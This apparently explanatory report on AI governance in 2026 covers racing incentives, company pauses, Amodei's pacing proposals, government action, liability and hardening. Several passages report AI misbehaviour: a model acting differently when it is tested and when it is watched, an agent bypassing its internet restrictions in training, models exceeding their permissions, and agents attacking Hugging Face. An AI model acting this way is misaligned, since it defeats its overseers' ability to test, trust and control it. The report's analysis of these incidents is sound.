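Suppose inspectors catch a company racing alone with probability *d*, early enough for its rival to start racing too, so that both get 2 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that cheats on an agreement gets 5 points if it isn't caught, so it can expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than the 4 points it would get if both companies kept the agreement, as long as *d* is greater than one third, so the inspectors don't have to catch every cheat.

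Inspections don't remove the problem completely. A company that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing guarantees it 2 points, while holding back gets it 2 only if the inspectors catch the rival. Inspections have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which restraint can last once each company trusts the other to hold back, but may never begin.

In a game that is already a stag hunt, inspection makes it easier for a company to hold back when it doubts that its rival will. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a lone racer in time, holding back makes sense for a company that puts the chance of its rival racing as high as 60 per cent. Without inspection, the limit is one in three.

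This all assumes that inspectors act in time, which will become harder as AI does more of the research. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind its competitors, but she argues that it might fall several months behind a competitor whose AI could do all its research. A bigger lead makes cheating more tempting. If racing alone were worth 8 points rather than 5, inspectors would have to catch two in three cheats instead of one in three.

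The companies partly describe their problem as one of trust. OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain in *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo the company published on 30 November 2026, that each developer must make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals keep. Players in a stag hunt face the same doubt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to hold back, so it would have the same reason to complain. Companies' actions are therefore better evidence than their statements.

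### What the companies have done

None of the leading developers paused after the open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt. Anthropic later pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's safety framework, revised in 2025, similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

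Sceptics can fairly cite Anthropic's change as evidence for their view. The company presents itself as more careful than its rivals, yet it gave up a promise to stop on its own when keeping that promise might have meant losing its position. A promise to pause only when far ahead of competitors is much easier to keep. But within months both companies had stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else, so their written policies were a poor guide to what they would do once alarmed.

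Two AI companies paused some of their work after the alarming attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

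OpenAI then began releasing the new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable but is less impressed by how it ended. The researchers who ran the safety tests found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI wanted to restart and also decided what evidence was enough, whereas regulators decided when the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again.

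On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume only once it was confident it had better safeguards. A few days later Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause significantly hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

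Anthropic delayed its next flagship model by six weeks. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100 others. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says no particular incident prompted the delay.

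Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, is scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of real danger. The rule would then add at most 84 days in total. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

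*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineering blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic mentioned it in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The blogger, a software engineer, therefore accepts that the company rescheduled something, but adds that its products still arrived on schedule. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

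It is hard to tell how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but a major index added the company at the end of the same day, which forced some funds to buy and may have raised the price. A delay that costs little would reassure a rival in a stag hunt only slightly, because a company that meant to race could afford to delay too.

These episodes show that an AI company can stop some valuable work for weeks without collapsing, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. But each stopped only part of its work and decided for itself when to start again. Rivals could carry on in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week that OpenAI paused. A company that is willing to lose six weeks because it expects to catch up may still refuse to stop for two years.

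### Amodei's call and the answers to it

Amodei's proposal of 12 September went beyond what one company could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

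He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one would behave. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are so informative that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

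His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei notes that some forms of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. He states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which shares its slogan.

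*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main exception. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

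The nine hours of agreement are limited evidence that the companies would stop. In both tables above, a company that intends to race gets more points if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. Promises are more credible when outsiders can check them, which makes Amodei's first step the most important for the other two. OpenAI has also committed to that step, but the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything a real employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying.

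On 30 November the companies' leaders spoke out again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Amodei asked Congress for a law that would include the waiting period described earlier and the power to forbid models. According to Diario TI, he prefers thresholds based on what a model can do rather than limits on compute, but proposes no specific values. He argues that compliance cannot be voluntary because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

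A law can make holding back a company's better choice even if its rival races, which inspection alone can't do. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would happen if a company that raced were sure to face a penalty worth more than 2 points. Companies wouldn't have to trust each other, provided that the same courts could reach all the serious competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

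thezvi asks whether Amodei would want a pause that bound every relevant party, and the question is a good one. Such a pause would answer the worry about authoritarian states but leave the other two reasons as they were. If Amodei's answer is yes, he sees a problem of trust or enforcement, and better verification might change his mind. If it is no, he would rather build AI carefully than have nobody build it, and verification would make no difference. thezvi suspects that it is no and would like him to say so. The blogger also finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if he turns out to be wrong about safety.

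Some of the companies' employees are more willing to stop than their leaders are. Ya Libnan reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees would be hard to replace, so they may have more influence than most groups of their size, though nobody has published a count.

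### What governments want

The US government forced two frontier models offline in June, but it doesn't want to stop the industry. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump's attitude as "all gas, no brakes" and calls agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable in 2026. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the industry's warnings met "political intransigence in Washington". On 29 September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

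That same day he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the companies would police themselves. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance.

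The accord is the nearest thing to a pact between the laboratories, and these milestones don't cover how fast anyone may train new models. Auditors could still make a later pact easier by giving rivals some independent evidence about each other. Ya Libnan reported no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, has dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", the charge that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

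Congress may become more willing to slow AI. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a law to slow AI would still need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. The Democrats also haven't agreed on how to proceed. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Lau and colleagues expect that US states may move faster, but a state can do little about a race between countries.

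The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel lets each side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. It doesn't commit either side to slow down, but it could be a first step toward exchanging inspectors.

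Geo News described China as wary of rules written in Washington, and Amodei's plan gives it some reason to be. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold back Chinese companies. A Chinese official could easily see this as a request to stay in second place. The Soviet Union had much the same objection to the Baruch Plan. In the tables, the follower gets fewer than 4 points when both sides hold back, because it stays behind, so it needs a better offer than the leader does. That offer might include access to chips for medical or industrial uses, but Amodei would then be giving up some of the leverage he wants to keep.

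Britain has gone furthest in its public statements. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Developers should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, they should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

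None of the four requires anyone to stop, although the ability to step in is close to the ability to halt a single system. Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but described itself as "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he admitted the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, since AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

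### Where the political will might come from

Most voters seem to want AI to slow down. Rodriguez cites a finding that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think it is moving too fast. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Politicians can read these figures in several ways. People who think AI is moving too fast may want a halt, stricter rules, or just more time to get used to it. The exit poll question covered AI together with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices, noise or land use. Such a voter might be satisfied if the company built its data centre somewhere else. Neither result shows what people would give up for a halt. A better poll would test whether they would accept a ten-year delay in new medicines, or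 China taking the lead. Still, the figures are evidence against the view that no politician could gain votes by slowing AI.

Philosophers have argued about what could turn this unease into a lasting ban. The debate began with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who considered ways humanity might survive very powerful AI. One is a "cultural plateau", in which societies ban dangerous AI research and keep the ban in force. They suggested that an accident might create support for a ban, and that campaigners should be ready to use one. They also raised the possibility that safety work might backfire by preventing the small accidents that would persuade people to prevent a large one.

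In their reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that accidents will persuade companies and states to stop. Companies can present a small accident as a fault they have since fixed, while a very large one may come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous model behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. And a strategy that makes serious accidents more likely in order to win support for a ban is hard to justify morally.

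The attack on Hugging Face is a fair test of part of this dispute. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so, as Amodei concedes, people can easily dismiss it. It still led two companies to pause and helped change his mind about speed. An accident without victims was therefore enough to persuade some of the people who understood it best, but by December it had not produced a law or led the US government to act.

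Sterri and Skjelbred put more hope in mass job losses, which a company can't pass off as a technical fault. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries at once, trade unions and small businesses might join with people who worry about extinction to demand an international ban on frontier research. The losses would have to be sudden, because if jobs disappeared gradually, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not having learned new skills.

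The two philosophers accept that their argument might give people who want a ban reason, in the short run, to support faster automation and to oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious. Unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power, worsen relations between countries, or leave more skilled people angry enough to misuse AI. A campaign would lose its credibility if it were found to have secretly encouraged the layoffs it was protesting against. The philosophers defend the idea partly by noting that societies generally allow employers to replace workers with machines.

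They also answer the objection that dangerous AI would exist before many people lost their jobs. They argue that AI development is so expensive that investors need to see profits along the way, so companies have to sell their models before building better ones. That was probably true in the industry's early years. It is less reassuring now that companies use their best models for their own research before selling them, because AI progress could then outpace the job losses.

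Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of a permanent ban on automation across a whole field because of worker unrest. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought the new machines in the early nineteenth century, failed. Their best counterexample is New Jersey, where the law still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. They say worries about automation inspired that law. But a ban of that kind costs a state very little, and a neighbouring state gains no power over New Jersey by allowing self-service.

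They doubt even more that unrest could produce a worldwide ban. If protests in Europe led to a European ban, the United States and China could carry on and would grow faster as a result. American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions to coordinate across borders, but that would require workers in every leading country to be both angry and free to organize, and China does not allow independent trade unions.

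Finally, Cappelen and colleagues point out that rapid automation makes a ban more popular but also harder to impose. The more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to remove, as Veitch also feared. A ban on new models alone would avoid part of this difficulty, but it would not give anyone their job back. Workers who had been replaced might well demand the removal of existing AI, which employers would by then find hardest to give up. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure how to weigh the extra support against the extra difficulty.

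## What can governance do short of a halt?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to slow AI down, and the companies' own pauses have lasted only weeks. In the meantime, people who want to reduce the danger can try to redirect development, so that companies build safer systems or build them in a better order. Or they can leave development alone and rely on lawsuits, tests, rules on use and better defences. Like a halt, much of this depends on someone having the power to refuse something.

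### Building the protection first

The best-known plan for redirecting technology is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. In the earlier example of designed viruses and fast vaccines, suppose the viruses are ten years away and the vaccines fourteen, so the world would be exposed for four years. Governments could close the gap by delaying the viruses or by finishing the vaccines four years sooner. The second option would not require anyone to give anything up.

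In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend this approach to research funders, regulators and philanthropists. It works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible. One of its examples is clean energy, which does the same job as coal with much less harm.

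Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) uses the example of clean energy to answer the founders of Mechanize. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before people were born who would be saved and who would be damned. Drago thinks believing technology is predestined lets people avoid responsibility for what they build.

The Mechanize founders had argued that societies can restrain a technology when a substitute does the same job about as cheaply. Drago points out that people can create the substitute. For a long time nothing could replace coal and oil at a similar price, so governments and investors funded solar and wind power before either could compete. Solar panels became roughly 20 per cent cheaper each time cumulative production doubled, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90 per cent. A society that can't refuse a technology today may therefore be able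 to fund a substitute that will let it refuse later.

But a cheap substitute doesn't remove the original. Renewables produce only about a third of the world's electricity (Drago's figure of close to half is roughly their share of generating capacity), and carbon emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024. Every tonne of coal left in the ground helps the climate a little, but if one AI system could cause a catastrophe, a safer rival with half the market would leave the danger in place.

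Drago proposes building AI that helps workers instead of AI that replaces them. He expects a large market for it, because people will pay for tools that keep them employed. He also hopes to recruit some of the few researchers able to advance the field, one of whom reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. He wants to start now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing this kind of AI, so he has a stake in the plan. He admits he can't guarantee it will work.

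Part of Drago's plan would make a halt harder. He wants small groups to run cheap models on their own machines, and he favours both open models and methods for training across many sites. Barnett lists training across many sites, along with the spread of untracked chips, among the ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI.

### Who chooses the direction?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023), which *The Direction of Technology* summarises, that people choose the direction of innovation. They write that whether new technology brings shared prosperity is "an economic, social, and political choice". They argue that by default new technology has served the powerful. For instance, better farming methods in the Middle Ages made lords richer, while peasants gained nothing in two hundred years.

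In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that AI could extend workers' judgement and create new tasks for them, but that companies have too little incentive to build it that way. They propose nine kinds of policy, including tax reform, stricter antitrust enforcement and investment in health care and education.

A tax can redirect technology without forbidding anything. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. If the government taxes wages at 25 per cent and machines at 5 per cent, the employer pays $62,500 for the worker and $57,750 for the machine. The employer buys the machine, even though it costs more before tax. If the tax rates were equal, the worker would be cheaper.

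*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market think tank AEI, draws on the economist Joshua Gans and objects that a technology's effects on jobs come from millions of business decisions, not from a plan made in Washington. That is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but less of a reason to keep a tax that favours machines, because equal tax rates would still leave those decisions to businesses.

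Market pressure is a more serious obstacle. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* says that replacing workers brings in revenue faster than redesigning their jobs, and AI companies need revenue to pay for their computing. At an event reported by The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu himself said that AI has great potential to create new tasks but "this is not the direction that AI is going".

These proposals are also mostly about jobs. A government could persuade companies to build AI for nurses without reducing catastrophic risk, since the model behind the nurses' software could also help an attacker.

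### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described a problem with all such plans in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. By 1974, when scientists first warned that the gases could damage the ozone layer, people all over the world had them in their refrigerators.

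Knowing little early on is a bigger problem for redirecting AI than for halting it, because a government that wants to favour a safer kind of AI has to know which kind is safer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who wanted AI to benefit everyone. Drago counts their donations among the choices that brought powerful AI decades closer, an outcome that a cautious donor probably would not have wanted.

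Waiting for better knowledge is also risky, because the design choices behind AI systems become much harder to change once the systems are widely adopted, as Acemoglu and other speakers warned on a panel covered by MIT Sloan.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. Because forecasts are so unreliable, he advised people to choose technologies they can correct cheaply and to keep looking for mistakes. For example, a hospital that keeps enough staff who can work without its AI can drop the AI if it proves harmful. This is negative capacity on a small scale, and the hospital doesn't have to predict what will go wrong.

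### Redirecting with money and redirecting with bans

Barnett claims that steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. This is right about bans and requirements, because a government can't enforce them against an unwilling developer without seeing what that developer is training.

To redirect AI with subsidies or purchases, a government needs only a budget and people who can judge whether it is getting what it paid for, not inspectors in China or a veto over any company. The American space programme bought integrated circuits when the market for them was still small, which gave their makers steady early demand, as Drago notes. The government didn't have to ban older electronics. A government could similarly pay for software that repairs security flaws or for factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine.

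Money can fail to achieve what a ban would, though. For example, Mint describes a plan for chips that only run existing models. Manufacturers already make some chips with a particular model built into the hardware, but these don't appeal much to buyers because better models appear so often. They would appeal more if nobody were training new frontier models. A government that relied on subsidies alone would be paying for chips that soon went out of date.

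Redirecting AI development is easier than halting it when a government only has to add something useful, such as a defence. When the government has to prevent a dangerous system from being built, redirecting is about as hard to enforce as a halt, though it may be easier politically because companies would still have new products to sell.

### Owning what nobody can stop

Some socialists accept that nobody can prevent automation but think people can still decide who owns it and who benefits. They argue that people always need to produce things, and that better ways of producing them win in the end. For instance, Cornelis Drebbel built a working submarine in 1620, and navies eventually adopted submarines, though it took well over a century for anyone to use one in combat. On this view, people lack control over their future because a few others own the technology, not because the technology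 was inevitable. These socialists hope for less than the left-accelerationists, who wanted to steer the technology itself.

Norway is an encouraging example. It couldn't choose whether there was oil under its part of the North Sea, but it taxes the profits heavily and saves much of the money in a public fund. Drago, however, who shares Keller's worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' work, points to the many oil states where rulers became rich and the people suffered.

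He also notes that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, once guessed there was a one in three chance that wages would fall below what people need to survive within the next 20 years. The company expects people to live on redistribution, investments or charity instead. Drago objects that this would make everyone depend on the generosity of a few people who already had immense power. If he is right, citizens would have to secure their share while employers still need them.

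Sharing ownership also requires a state strong enough to tax or take over some of the richest companies in the world against their wishes. It is a remedy for poverty and concentrated power, but it doesn't make dangerous technology safe, as the disaster at the Soviet state-owned reactor at Chernobyl showed.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments don't need drastic measures such as a halt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly enough for people to adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan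 told Mounk that he still expected the main effects to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, its term for attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. It says that too many people already know how to build such AI, and that as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits. It also warns that relying on a few models would be dangerous because a flaw in one would affect everyone who used it, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people ran Microsoft Windows.

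Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks occur, rather than in the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or phishing. But email filters can detect suspicious patterns and browsers can block fraudulent websites, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

Their view relies more on a power to refuse than it first appears. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and ignores traffic laws. They expect this to "lead to immediate shutdown and redesign", which requires someone able to shut the robot down. They also assume that organisations will try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A hospital can drop a faulty program, such as the one they describe that missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and a medical regulator can withhold approval. Because these small refusals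 already happen, they are a more secure basis for governance than a halt that nobody has arranged.

But customers can refuse only what a company offers them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that risks come mainly from deploying AI, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal test. Hugging Face did stop the intrusion itself, without knowing who was behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence.

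The follow-up *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) clarifies that the argument about slow adoption applies to jobs, not to misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Whether misuse becomes catastrophic depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. The paper warns that governments that neglect to prepare may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

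### When a developer fails and nobody can refuse

Suppose that a developer's new model turns out to be dangerous and that no government can keep it off the market. Some tools would still help:

| Tool | What happens next | What it still helps against |
|---|---|---|
| A ban or licence for models | Nothing, since nobody can enforce it | Nothing |
| Liability | Victims sue after the harm | Harm that a court can trace and the company can pay for |
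| Tests and incident reports | People learn of the danger | Harm that informed people can avoid |
| Rules on use | Authorities punish users they can find | Careless or criminal use within their borders |
| Hardening | Defences work or fail, whoever built the model | Hacking, fraud and disease outbreaks |

**Liability** depends least on new institutions. In *Slippery slop* (2026), Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such cases go forward. She also wants the authorities to hold executives responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and similar breaches.

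The threat of a lawsuit works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $6 billion on removing the risk, although doing so would prevent about eight times that much in expected damage. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the case.

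Compulsory insurance would help because insurers would assess the risk beforehand. But it depends on a legal power to stop a company from operating if nobody will insure it.

**Tests** have the same difficulty. Public TV reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Without that power, a company can release a model even when testers can't tell whether it is safe. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra.

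Safety tests can still work without the power to ban a product if the people who read the results are also the ones in danger. When the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP published its first crash tests in 1997, the Rover 100 received one star out of four. The programme couldn't ban the car, but buyers cared about their own safety, and Rover soon stopped making it. A business that buys an AI model to write software has much less reason to care whether the same model might help someone attack a power station.

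Accident reports are useful mainly to people who can act on them. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) complains that companies in California have fifteen days to report an AI catastrophe, and that no government body has the power to do anything about it. Companies may also fail to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the EU's reporting requirement has important gaps, and mentions two breaches from May and June 2026 that became known only later.

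Even so, reports give legislators evidence they would otherwise lack. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be enough votes in the new US Congress to override a veto of bills that require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. He also suggests requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. This security rule would also be a conditional pause on training, and somebody would have to enforce it.

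**Rules on use** govern the people who use AI. They suit harms such as deepfakes and unfair hiring, because the authorities can usually find the person or company responsible. They don't reach a foreign criminal, or a model that does harm before anyone has put it to use.

Between states, nobody can punish a user who breaks the rules. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, therefore favours restraints that benefit each country whatever its rivals do. He thinks the world can no longer stop the race, but that countries could agree on two such restraints:

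- A human must authorise every use of lethal force.
- Major powers must have a direct line for crises in which an automated system raises an alarm.

In the terms of the earlier tables, each side would get more points by holding back even if the other raced.

This is convincing for the direct line. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, although they trusted each other little. The rule on lethal force is more doubtful. Amir himself says that AI shortens military decisions from hours to minutes, so an army that waits for a human may lose to one that doesn't. Since around 1980, American warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because sailors may have only seconds to react. A rule that covers only nuclear weapons is easier to keep, because neither country would be safer if it let software decide to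 use them. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any such decision.

**Hardening** society depends least on what developers do. The World Economic Forum's *Cyber resilience was always the goal. Frontier AI makes it urgent* (2026) predicts that AI will soon find and test every serious weakness that organisations leave exposed to the internet, regardless of who identifies it first. Repairing these weaknesses helps against any attacker, including criminals, foreign armies and AI agents that have escaped from a test.

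But defenders have to be very thorough. If an organisation has 1,000 exposed systems and a 99.9 per cent chance of repairing each in time, the chance that it repairs them all in time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. Big companies may reach that standard with the help of AI. The World Economic Forum notes that smaller firms and public bodies are often more exposed.

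Some of the best defences against biological weapons rely on somebody other than the AI developer refusing to help. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and whether the sequence is dangerous, and decline to ship it. Governments can enforce such checks without controlling any AI model. Better ventilation and stockpiled masks would help even if the checks failed. None of these measures would be sure to stop an AI system much more capable than the people defending against it, and MIRI's researchers disagree most with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

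Hardening also works better if dangerous abilities spread slowly. In *Locked Down* (2026), Leicht expects that without intervention, open models on ordinary computers will eventually pose the same risks as today's frontier models. Stopping one developer would then only delay those risks, but hospitals and water companies could use the delay to replace old software, which can take them years.

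## What are the dangers of relying on a halt?

A worldwide halt would need an authority able to stop AI work anywhere, and that authority could be dangerous even if it did its job. By contrast, lawsuits, insurance and checks on DNA orders spread the power to refuse among many people, each with only a little of it. A halt might also lead to a rush of development when it ends, let less careful developers take the lead, delay cures, protect the leading companies from competition, or tempt people to neglect other precautions. These objections apply even if a halt is possible.

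### Surveillance and world government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks we were lucky that these are hard to produce.

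Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law or work together dependably to solve global problems, and a few people would always be willing to cause mass destruction whatever happened to them. Bostrom concludes that general protection against "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require extremely effective policing inside every state and strong governance above them.

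To show how far such policing could go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software scans for suspicious activity, and officers can send police or a drone. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building this. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and declines to judge whether the protection would be worth the danger. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show that a better way was possible. Hobson and Corry (2023) see his paper as the most dramatic sign yet that an uncritical focus on security leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance".

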